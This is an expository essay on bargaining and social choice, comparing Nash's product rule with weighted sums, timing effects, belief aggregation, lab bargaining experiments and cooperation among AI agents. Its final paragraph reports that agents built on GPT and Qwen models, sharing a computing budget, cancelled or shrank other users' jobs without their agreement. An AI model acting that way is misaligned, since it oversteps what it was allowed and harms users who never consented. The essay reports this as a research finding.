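If the agents wait until tomorrow and then maximise the product of their utilities, each gets half an hour whether A's work is ordinary or urgent. A's utility is ½ if the work is ordinary and 2 if it is urgent, which averages 1.25, and B's is ½. If they settle today, they can agree that B takes the whole hour if A's work is ordinary and A takes it if the work is urgent. A's expected utility is then 2, and B's is still ½.

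This plan also maximises the product of their expected utilities. Suppose B initially gets the hour in both cases. As A takes over urgent minutes, each unit of expected utility A gains lowers B's by a quarter of a unit. The product is therefore x(1 − x/4), where x is A's expected utility, and it rises until x = 2, when A has the whole urgent hour. Any further gain for A must come from the ordinary hour and lowers B's expected utility by as much as A gains, so the product falls.

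Both agents can do better by settling before the uncertainty is resolved than by waiting. If A leaves B six minutes of the urgent hour, A expects 1.8 and B expects 0.55. The table compares the two stages under four rules. The egalitarian rule makes the agents' gains equal on a fixed common scale and as large as possible.

| Rule | Expected utilities if they wait: A, B | Expected utilities if they settle today: A, B |
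|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 1.25, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1.25, 0.50 | 1.54, 0.62 |
| Egalitarian | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Sum with weights of ½ for A and 1 for B | 2.00, 0.50 | 2.00, 0.50 |

Only adding utilities gives the same result whether the agents settle before or after the uncertainty is resolved. If they wait, multiplying implicitly weights A and B equally when the work is ordinary and in the ratio 1 to 4 when it is urgent. Because these ratios differ, both agents could gain by agreeing today to exchange a concession in one case for a concession in the other, but by tomorrow they will know which case they are in and it will be too late to trade. The laptop maker and the chip supplier lost out in the same way when they applied Nash's rule to each case separately.

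### Myerson's timing theorem

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid this kind of loss. Let F be a rule that picks a list of utilities from any feasible set. Suppose that the feasible set will be S with probability λ and T otherwise. Agents who plan ahead can choose any mixture of a point in S and a point in T, and we can write the set of these mixtures as λS + (1 − λ)T. A rule is linear if planning ahead and waiting always give the same expected utilities:

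$$F(\lambda S+(1-\lambda)T)=\lambda F(S)+(1-\lambda)F(T)$$

Myerson's first theorem is that a linear rule which always picks an efficient point must be utilitarian, meaning that it maximises a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem.

If the rule is linear and efficient, the average of its choices in S and T is efficient in the combined problem, so it maximises some weighted sum there. F(S) must maximise that sum over S, and F(T) must maximise it over T, because otherwise the agents could raise the total by changing what they do in one of the cases. The same reasoning gives a single set of weights for any finite number of problems, and a limiting argument extends this to all problems.

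Linearity is a strong demand, since one might not mind if planning ahead changed the result in everybody's favour. The second theorem therefore uses concavity, which replaces the equals sign with "at least as much for every agent". Nobody should expect to lose by settling early. If a rule is concave and efficient and also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. (Efficiency here means that no alternative is better for everyone.)

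Settling early under the product can leave an agent worse off, though nobody loses by it in the table. Suppose that tomorrow there will be, with equal probability, either an ordinary hour to divide or no hour but a benefit worth 1 that only A can use. If the agents wait, they split the hour when there is one, so A expects 0.75 and B expects 0.25. If they settle today, maximizing the product of their expected utilities gives B the entire hour to offset A's possible windfall, so each expects 0.5 and A would rather wait.

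This example largely explains why so few rules survive. The old division of the hour is still efficient after we add the windfall, so any other division hurts someone. A concave rule therefore has to keep the old division, however large a windfall we add and whoever gets it. If a rule trades one agent's utility smoothly against another's, its rate of exchange then can't depend on how well off the agents are, and only a weighted sum has a constant rate. The egalitarian rule is exempt from this constraint because it never accepts a loss for one agent in return for a gain for another, so it has no rate of exchange.

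Both surviving rules need a fixed common scale, and many people adopt the product to avoid needing one. Baris (2018) tries to avoid this requirement in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*. Baris replaces Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weakened form of linearity and keeps the other three axioms. The result is a form of relative utilitarianism that adds the agents' proportional gains. Baris argues that it does better than the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules when agents face a lottery over future problems. Pivato defends the same rule in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*.

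The weakening is unavoidable, because no scale-invariant rule can be fully linear and efficient unless it gives one agent all the weight. But it still lets the outcome depend on when the agents rescale their utilities. If A and B rescale separately for the ordinary hour and the urgent hour, every division ties in both cases, and a careless tie-break could inefficiently give A the ordinary hour and B the urgent one. If they rescale once for both cases together, A's best possible expectation is 2.5 and B's is 1, and the rule selects the efficient plan. So agents who use proportional gains still have to choose a scale before they know which problem they face.

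### When only the disagreement point is uncertain

Sometimes agents know what they can achieve together but not what will happen if they fail to agree. For example, a firm and a union may know the profits they have to share but not how a court would rule on a strike. Multiplying utilities works much better in this case. Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points*, use a timing condition for such cases in an axiomatic argument for Nash's solution.

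Suppose again that an hour on the machine is worth 1 to each agent, and that A has an even chance of being able to use it for 24 minutes without any agreement. If the agents wait to find out, the product rule gives A 42 minutes if it has that option and 30 if it doesn't, for an average of 36. If they settle today, A's expected fallback is 12 minutes, so A gets those 12 plus half of the other 48, which is also 36.

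The match is exact because the frontier is a straight line. On a curved frontier, waiting produces an average of two different points on the curve, which falls inside it. Suppose that A and B can reach any non-negative utilities with x² + y² ≤ 1, and that A's fallback is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 while B's is 0. If they wait, A expects 0.775 and B expects 0.622. If they settle early under the product rule, A gets 0.772 and B gets 0.635. Settling early therefore raises their combined expected utility but leaves A very slightly worse off.

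Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterises a whole family of "linear" solutions for this setting. It includes both Nash's solution and the egalitarian one. A preference for rules that don't depend on timing therefore singles out the weighted sum only if the agents are unsure what they can achieve together. (A weighted sum handles uncertain fallbacks trivially, since it ignores them.)

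### Agreeing on an exchange rate

Stuart Armstrong reached a similar view by considering what the agents themselves would want. Two players can split four euros 1–3, 2–2 or 3–1. One of them will also be able to take an aircraft carrier and leave the other with nothing, but neither knows yet who it will be. If they bargain after finding out, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the lucky player a roughly even chance of the carrier; otherwise, the lucky player gets 1 euro and the other gets 3. Before finding out, each player therefore has about a 25 per cent chance of the carrier and an expected 1 euro in cash. If they agree in advance that whoever can take the carrier will take it, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. Both should prefer the advance agreement if they value a carrier at more than a few euros.

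In general, Armstrong proposes that the players agree on a positive number μ and then maximise U₁ + μU₂ in whichever game they face. He proves that this is efficient across the whole lottery of games, and that any efficient policy has this form. The same holds for a series of games if the games are independent. If one game is for a left shoe and the next is for the right one, the result of the first changes the value of the second, so the players have to plan for both together.

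The players will disagree about μ, because each wants the value that favours them. Armstrong accepts that they have to bargain over it and may as well use Nash's rule or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for that single decision. In a later essay, *Gains from trade*, he suggests a formula that sets each player's utility at 0 for the default and 1 for that player's ideal outcome, then adds the results. Armstrong imagines a creature that has a leaf and could gain a galaxy's worth of leaves by trading with the New Republic, which controls the galaxy. Because the creature could gain so much, the formula divides its utilities by an enormous number, and the republic gets nearly everything it wants. Armstrong regards this as a fair reflection of the difference in power.

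Treutlein objects that this formula, like other normalised sums, can leave a player worse off than with no agreement. He also argues that uncertainty about the game gives no reason to avoid the product, because the players can define the feasible set by their expected utilities over all the games and maximise the product there. Every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum, so doing so is no particular reason to prefer a rule.

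In the machine example, maximising the product today gives an efficient plan. Its implicit weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, and the agents can use that ratio, with a tie-breaking rule, in whichever case comes up. Armstrong's argument rules out bargaining afresh in every game. Treutlein proves a parallel result for agents who act separately in distant places. If their options vary smoothly and they maximise sums with different weights, they miss an outcome that all of them would prefer.

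A plan of this kind has to bind the agents. If A's work turns out to be ordinary, the plan gives A nothing, whereas a new bargain would give A half an hour. A accepted that risk in return for getting the hour if its work was urgent, but it can no longer get that benefit. If nobody can enforce the plan and A can't be trusted to keep it, B has no reason to give up the hour when A's work is urgent, and the agents go back to splitting each hour as it comes.

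### Atlanta or Boston

Garrabrant defends sticking to such plans, and therefore rejects the independence axiom. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so with only these two options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job offer in California. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They decide to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already benefits so much from the likely move to California.

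The product can produce this pattern. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 2 and 2 to Alice and 1, 4 and 10 to Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 | 10.4 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 | 10.8 |

One of the last two plans mixes Atlanta with a chance of California, and the other mixes Boston with the same chance of California. By the independence axiom, the couple should rank these plans in the same order as Atlanta and Boston. Adding utilities preserves that order, but multiplying them reverses it.

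The standard defence of the axiom is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent predictably worse off. As Harwood notes, philosophers have offered such arguments for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose the couple first choose the plan with Atlanta over the plan with Boston. When the job offer falls through, a trader offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston when Atlanta and Boston are the only options, so they pay for the switch, although they could have had Boston for free by choosing the other plan at the start.

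Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay. They are "updateless", meaning they carry out the policy they would have chosen in advance, even after learning that the best part of it won't happen. Bob could have had California, and that possibility still counts in deciding what is fair to Alice. Garrabrant says that even a couple who never discussed the matter until the offer fell through can ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do that.

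This blocks the money pump. The drawback is that two couples with the same tastes and the same two cities to choose from may have to choose differently because one couple once had a chance of a job in California. That is easy to accept if Bob made a promise, but harder if he didn't, because he then gives up Boston for an agreement that exists only in hindsight.

One could save the axiom by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "Atlanta after missing out on California" differs from plain "Atlanta", and having the couple maximise the expected value of a single utility function over these outcomes. But the function would also have to depend on the offer's earlier probability, and then the axiom hardly restricts anything. With the numbers above, the couple would choose Boston after a failed offer if the offer's chance had been 10 per cent instead of 80, even though the outcome and the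 event are the same in both cases.

A more practical objection is that Alice and Bob should buy insurance from each other. Living in Boston instead of Atlanta gives Bob 3 more units of utility and Alice 1 less. If Bob could promise to compensate her whenever they end up in Boston, both might prefer that arrangement to living in Atlanta. Garrabrant agrees that if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum at that rate and compensate each other afterwards. He chose the example of where to live because compensation for such a large decision is hard to arrange. The disagreement about independence therefore matters most when people can't compensate each other.

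Ex ante prioritarianism is the view that we should give extra weight to people whose expectations are poor. Critics make a related charge against it, that it can recommend a sequence of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. Maximising the product is a view of this kind, because it maximises the sum of the logarithms of expected utilities. In the machine example, agents who reapply the product once they know the type of work expect 1.25 and 0.5, although another plan would have given them 1.8 and 0.55. They can avoid this by sticking to a plan, as Garrabrant recommends, but then they must let possibilities that never came about affect what they do. Someone who adds utilities with fixed weights doesn't face this choice.

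### Paperclips, staples and a coin

Wei Dai, whose work on updateless decision theory Treutlein cites, described two AI systems with incompatible goals. One wants at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. They could fight, and perhaps both fail, or merge into a single system that serves them both.

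Suppose the merged system would succeed with probability 0.95 if it made paperclips and 0.94 if it made staples. If it maximised the sum of the two utilities, it would make only paperclips, and the staple-maker, knowing this, would refuse to merge. Tossing a fair coin to decide which to make would give the two systems expected utilities of 0.475 and 0.47, which both might prefer to a war. But no agent that maximises expected utility can strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Dai concluded that two rational systems might agree to merge only into one that is irrational by the usual standard.

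The two systems can resolve this by tossing a coin they both trust and then building a successor that maximises the winner's utility function. The successor satisfies every axiom, and only the agreement to toss the coin departs from them. The right odds depend on the disagreement point, since a system that expected to win a war nine times in ten would hold out for better than even odds.

Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, thinks an arbitrator should obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and therefore shouldn't strictly prefer a coin toss. He considers an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people, and offers three explanations for why tossing a coin seems better than simply choosing. People may care about the procedure itself, and feel better about losing a public toss than about being passed over. A toss is also the obvious way to break a tie between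 equally good options, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. To set these explanations aside, Peitler asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He doubts that we would still give up rationality for the toss.

Peitler derives the relative utilitarian rule, which Armstrong's formula also gives, from two axioms about randomising and without assuming the full independence of irrelevant alternatives. As evidence that arbitrators share his view of fairness, he cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports deciding clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence, because arbitrators usually decide who is in the right, which a coin toss can't determine.

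Peitler's explanations also omit the coin's role in the deal between the paperclip-maker and the staple-maker. Neither cares about procedure, and the options aren't tied, but the coin makes both willing to sign. An arbitrator who can impose a decision doesn't need the coin to get their agreement.

### When the agents disagree about the odds

All these plans rely on the agents sharing the same probabilities. When they don't, even unanimous agreement can be a poor guide. Mongin and Pivato distinguish a Pareto principle that respects people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved from one that respects their preferences afterwards. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) illustrates the difference with two gentlemen considering a duel.

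The first gentleman values winning the duel at 1 and losing it at −5. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. Each thinks he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, so both want to fight. But they agree only because each expects to win, and at least one of them is badly mistaken. Economists call this spurious unanimity. If a group averages both their utilities and their probabilities, it decides against the duel.

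Dietrich is mainly concerned with what happens when new information arrives. The three possibilities are that the first gentleman is stronger, that the second is stronger, and that the second has a superior weapon. The first gentleman gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that there is no superior weapon. The table shows the expected utility of fighting, where the group's utilities are always an arithmetic mean.

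| Whose view | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group with the arithmetic mean of their beliefs | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group with the geometric mean of their beliefs | −0.74 | 0.01 |

A group that starts with the arithmetic mean of the gentlemen's beliefs gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If it learned that there was no superior weapon and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule, fighting would be worth 0.08. But if it averaged the gentlemen's updated beliefs instead, fighting would be worth −0.19, so it would drop its earlier plan to fight in that case.

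The geometric mean avoids this. When the group learns an event E, each member i divides their probability for every remaining state s by their own probability for E. With weights βᵢ that add up to 1,

$$\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i(s)}{p_i(E)}\right)^{\beta_i}=\frac{\prod_i p_i(s)^{\beta_i}}{\prod_i p_i(E)^{\beta_i}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every state, so it cancels when the group rescales its probabilities to add up to 1. The group therefore ends up with the same beliefs whether updating comes before or after averaging.

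Dietrich proves that this combination, a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted geometric mean of beliefs, is the only one that meets four conditions, except when there are exactly two states. The group must maximise expected utility, update by Bayes' rule and respond continuously to its members' preferences. When its members share all their beliefs, it must also be indifferent between two options whenever they all are. If there is no uncertainty about the state, the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

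The geometric mean here combines probabilities, not utilities, so it doesn't support the Nash product. Dietrich mentions that a group could also combine its members' utilities geometrically. The group would still be fully rational, but it would radically violate the Pareto principle, as does an observer who multiplies utilities after the coin toss and then averages the results.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, question whether one theorem should settle both what a group should believe and how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. The first is a question about evidence, and the right way to pool beliefs may depend on how the members got their information, while the second is an ethical question. They derive a weighted sum of utilities from an axiom that places no restriction on the group's beliefs.

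Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, respect the agents' own expectations instead, spurious or not. They consider a single agent, such as a robot, that acts over time for several people with different beliefs. Suppose that its policy is efficient by the lights of those people, so that it maximises a sum of their expected utilities with weights wᵢ, each person using their own probabilities. After an observation h, the part of that sum which the agent can still affect is

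$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(h)\,E_i[u_i\mid h]$$

Person i's weight has gone from wᵢ to wᵢPᵢ(h). Whoever gave the observation a higher probability gains influence over what happens next.

In effect, the policy places bets between the people it serves. Suppose that a light will turn red or green before the machine becomes free, and that the hour is worth 1 to each agent. A is 90 per cent sure of red and B is 90 per cent sure of green. An even split gives each an expected utility of ½. If A gets the hour after red and B gets it after green, each expects 0.9. Maximizing the product of their expected utilities leads to the same plan, so the shift in weights occurs with multiplying as well as adding. The shift can become extreme over many observations. If A gives red a 60 per cent chance in each of ten independent rounds and B gives it 40 per cent, ten reds in a row leave A with about 58 times B's weight.

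This approach lets the gentlemen fight the duel. The first gave the news about the weapon a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so if they started with equal weights, the first now counts for three times as much. Under Dietrich's approach their weights stay the same, but the group may overrule them both. Two people building a robot together have to consent to its policy, and each will want the bet because each expects to win. A government deciding on their behalf doesn't need their consent in the same way, and it can reasonably refuse to stage a duel that both want only because they disagree about who will survive.

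## How people and artificial agents settle conflicting aims

Nash's solution is scale invariant, so it also predicts that changing the unit of someone's utility won't change the agreement people reach. An early test by Nydegger and Owen in 1975 went against this. Ten pairs of students each divided 60 poker chips, which were worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. Nash's rule gives each player 30 chips, but every pair gave 40 to the first player and 20 to the second, so that both earned 40 cents. However, the test relied on the assumption that everyone's utility was proportional to money, which a defender of Nash need not accept.

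### Dividing lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a 1979 experiment that avoids this assumption. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning a prize set for that player, and otherwise gets nothing. If they don't agree in time, both get nothing. On a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the prize, a player's expected utility is their share of the tickets, whatever their attitude to risk, and a larger prize changes only the unit of that scale. Nash's rule therefore gives each player 50 tickets, regardless of what the prizes are or who knows them.

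The players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. In some pairs both players knew both prizes, while in others each knew only their own. Each player played four games against different opponents. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 got than player 2, on average.

| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 may have | Gap when both know both prizes | Gap when each knows only their own |
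|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes split the tickets almost equally, as Nash's rule predicts. When players knew both prizes and the prizes differed, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. Equal expected winnings would have required a gap of 50. The average in the third game lies between equal tickets and equal expected winnings, and Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, reports that individual agreements tended to cluster around those two divisions.

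So people who knew the stakes compared their gains but didn't add them. In the third game, moving a ticket from player 1 to player 2 raises total expected winnings by 2.5 cents, so giving player 2 every ticket maximizes the total. The agreements moved the other way, towards the egalitarian rule with money as the common unit.

The results of the second game are evidence against the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Player 1 could have up to 100 tickets and player 2 at most 60, so the rule would produce a gap of 25 tickets, but the average gap was less than 2 in both conditions.

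It is tempting to conclude that people who can't compare their gains bargain as Nash's axioms require. But they might simply be splitting equally whatever both of them can count. Roth and Malouf ran a further experiment to tell these explanations apart. Players divided chips that they could exchange for cash, and in some games each chip for player 2 used up as much of the total as two chips for player 1:

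$$x_1+2x_2\le 150$$

If utility is proportional to money over such small sums, the product is largest when player 1 gets 75 chips and player 2 gets 37.5. However, when players didn't know what the other's chips were worth, they usually took 50 each. The average gap between their shares was 2 to 7 chips, depending on the game and the cash values, instead of 37.5. Not knowing the stakes led people to split the chips they could see about equally, which matches Nash's solution for lottery tickets but not for these chips.

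Most pairs accepted an unequal outcome when equality would have wasted tickets. In another game, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, and giving one player more didn't leave fewer for the other. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 and 30, and one chose 30 each.

### Who knows the prizes

The comparison of gains could depend on what either player knows. Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge matters in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*. They gave one player in each pair a possible prize of $20 and the other $5, and varied who knew both prizes and whether the players had been told who knew what. The disagreement rates below come from the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*.

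| Who knows both prizes | Tickets the $20 player most often gets | Disagreement, players told who knows what | Disagreement, players not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 50 or 20 | 19% | 33% |
| Both | 50 or 20 | 17% | 26% |

If the $20 player gets 20 tickets and the $5 player gets 80, each expects $4. This division became common only when the $5 player, who benefits from comparing the prizes, knew both. According to Crawford's lectures, *Behavioural Economics* (2013), $20 players who were the only ones to know both prizes usually refused to reveal their own. Many of the $5 players suspected unfair treatment but settled for half the tickets.

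Disagreement was most frequent, at 33 per cent, when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player had been told what the other knew. A $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, but the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was a bluff. In the conditions where players weren't told who knew what, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they reached agreement less often. Roth found that these effects cancelled out in their average payoff.

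These failures are a problem for Nash's solution as a prediction, because the solution always selects an agreement when one can benefit both sides. Crawford thinks the players used ideas of fairness mainly to coordinate. Many divisions are better for both players than nothing, so each needs some idea of where the other will stop. Equal money and equal tickets are both obvious stopping points, and having two makes a clash more likely. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, point out that equal splits can have other causes, such as a dislike of inequality or guilt about letting someone down, and that experiments of this kind can't easily separate them.

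Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, tested whether expectations alone could change how players divided lottery tickets. Both players knew that one prize was $40 and the other $10. For the first 15 games, they unknowingly played against a computer, which accustomed one group to an equal split of the tickets and another to a split of about 20 to 80. They then played members of their own group, and each player could see how the other had fared in recent games. Players with different expectations got different payoffs, although the prizes and the rules were the same.

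What a computer did earlier can change which division bargainers settle on, and this is a good reason not to infer the right division from their behaviour. If whatever they settled on were right, equal tickets and a 20–80 split would both be right in the same game. The $20 players who kept quiet about their prizes also got half the tickets, but that doesn't show that the $5 players' complaint was mistaken.

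### Asking for the best compromise

People with nothing to gain may be better judges. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
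|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Each of four conditions had 102 participants, who saw the figures as text alone, with one of two kinds of chart, or with both. The researchers generated the scenarios systematically because a philosopher who picks a single case can choose one that supports a preferred theory. When the two rules favoured different proposals, people strongly preferred the one with the largest product.

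Participants could see that proposal two saved more money in total, and most still didn't want it. This is fairly direct evidence against adding up the figures as they stand. Reluctance to compare people doesn't explain the result, because a dollar or a day was the same unit for every group. So if the result supports multiplying, it does so because people find the resulting compromises fair, not because they think the scale is unknown.

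It is less clear that people were multiplying. In one set of scenarios, every figure was 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product strictly disagree only when one option gives all three groups 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third 1. Someone who cared only about the worst-off group, or who liked equality, would make the same choice as someone who multiplied. A second set, with figures drawn at random between 1 and 101, allows more varied conflicts. Moore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bruner in which people preferred a larger total to a better outcome for the worst off, so concern for the worst off is probably not the whole explanation.

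A utilitarian could accept the participants' choice too, because dollars aren't utilities. If each group's utility is the square root of what it saves, proposal three totals 21.4 and proposal two totals 21.1. The wording of the question may also matter, since asking for the best "compromise" suggests that every group should get something. Participants might answer differently if asked which proposal does the most good.

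Moore and colleagues put the scenarios to GPT-4 and several other language models of the time, and found important mismatches with people's judgements. Current models may not show the same mismatches, but the finding is a reason to check which rule a model follows before asking it to arbitrate.

### When agents follow different rules

Two agents can know each other's utilities exactly and still fail to cooperate because one adds them up and the other doesn't. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this further uncertainty, about the other agent's rule for choosing among outcomes. They consider AI systems that companies train separately and then use to negotiate with each other.

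Their simplest example is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If their choices differ, neither gets anything.

| Rule | What it recommends | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | Both choose B | 4 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | Both choose S | 2 | 2 |
| Nash product | Toss a fair coin between the two | 3 | 1.5 |

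If player 1 follows the sum and player 2 follows the egalitarian rule, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses S, and both get 0. Both would have got something if they had followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was. The problem depends on the game being lopsided. If the two good outcomes were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every rule that treats the players alike could accept a fair coin toss.

Stastny and colleagues also built a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents' combined payoff is highest when they always collect certain coins together, but this benefits one of them more. Under a rule that takes inequality into account, the agent that benefits less may sometimes take a coin alone.

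One of the learning methods tested is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent works out which behaviour maximises its chosen measure of welfare, cooperates on those terms, and punishes departures from them. This works well when both agents use the same measure. When they don't, an agent that takes a coin because its own rule allows it can look like a cheat to the other. In the experiments, learning methods that usually produce cooperation failed in games where agents could disagree in this way, even though the tit-for-tat agents fully knew each other's rewards.

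Stastny and colleagues propose giving each agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one, so that it can look for a rule that the other also accepts. In their experiments this significantly increased cooperation, but it makes the more flexible agent easier to exploit. In the B and S game, suppose that player 1 would accept either the sum or the egalitarian rule. Player 2's developer can then get 2 instead of 1 by training player 2 to accept only the egalitarian rule. If player 1's developer likewise trains player 1 to accept only the sum, both get 0. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between cooperation and exploitability as fundamental, and no set of acceptable rules removes it.

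### One agent for everyone, or one each

Agents built on language models can talk to each other, so they might settle on a rule before acting. That hasn't made coordination easy. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings:

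- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers want their fixes merged into shared software before a deadline.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- A group shares a food order or a booking, and one member makes a special request, such as paying more than an even share so that others pay less.

The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The agents in these teams could send each other messages or comments.

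| Setting | Measure of success | Opus 5: team, coordinator | Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
| Software fixes | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 71%, 84% | 65%, 74% |

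In the fourth setting, the coordinator fulfilled the special request about twice as often as the team did.

None of this compares adding utilities with multiplying them. For the computing budget, the researchers scored everyone by a weighted sum they had defined themselves. A user's completed jobs were worth 10, 16 or 24 points, multiplied by a weight for that user's priority. The agents never saw these points and had to infer priorities from the deadlines and consequences that users described. With the software fixes, the coordinator followed the value order in 97 to 100 per cent of pairs of merged fixes, compared with 19 to 49 per cent for the teams. It therefore behaved much as if it were maximising a weighted sum, with the comparisons between users already implied by their requests. In the clinic every urgent patient counted equally, and in the group bookings the score depended on one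 person's request.

The coordinator also had more information, because it received every user's request, while each agent in a team started with only its own user's. This explains part of the gap. In the group bookings, someone had sent the ordering agent the request in at least 94 per cent of cases, but the agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The agent honoured the request far more often when it had the request in view. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without the check.

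But agents often failed to act on what they knew. In 57 per cent of the missed cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 agent responsible had all the facts by its last action but didn't make the booking. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. These failures have little to do with how to weigh one user against another.

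A shared rule helped a great deal when the difficulty was setting priorities. For the software fixes, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team leader who cut the last item. Teams then reached 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the coordinator had. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller raised the Opus 5 team from 71 to 95 per cent, also above its coordinator. Having a separate agent for each user therefore need not give worse results if someone can set a common procedure. When companies train their agents separately, there may be nobody who can set one.

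The scores also don't reflect whether users consented. In the computing setting, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score adds up the value of finished jobs, but a user whose job was cancelled might prefer not to share the budget at all. Users' requests were also fixed in these scenarios, so no user could gain by exaggerating, as people can when an arbitrator adds up reported utilities.
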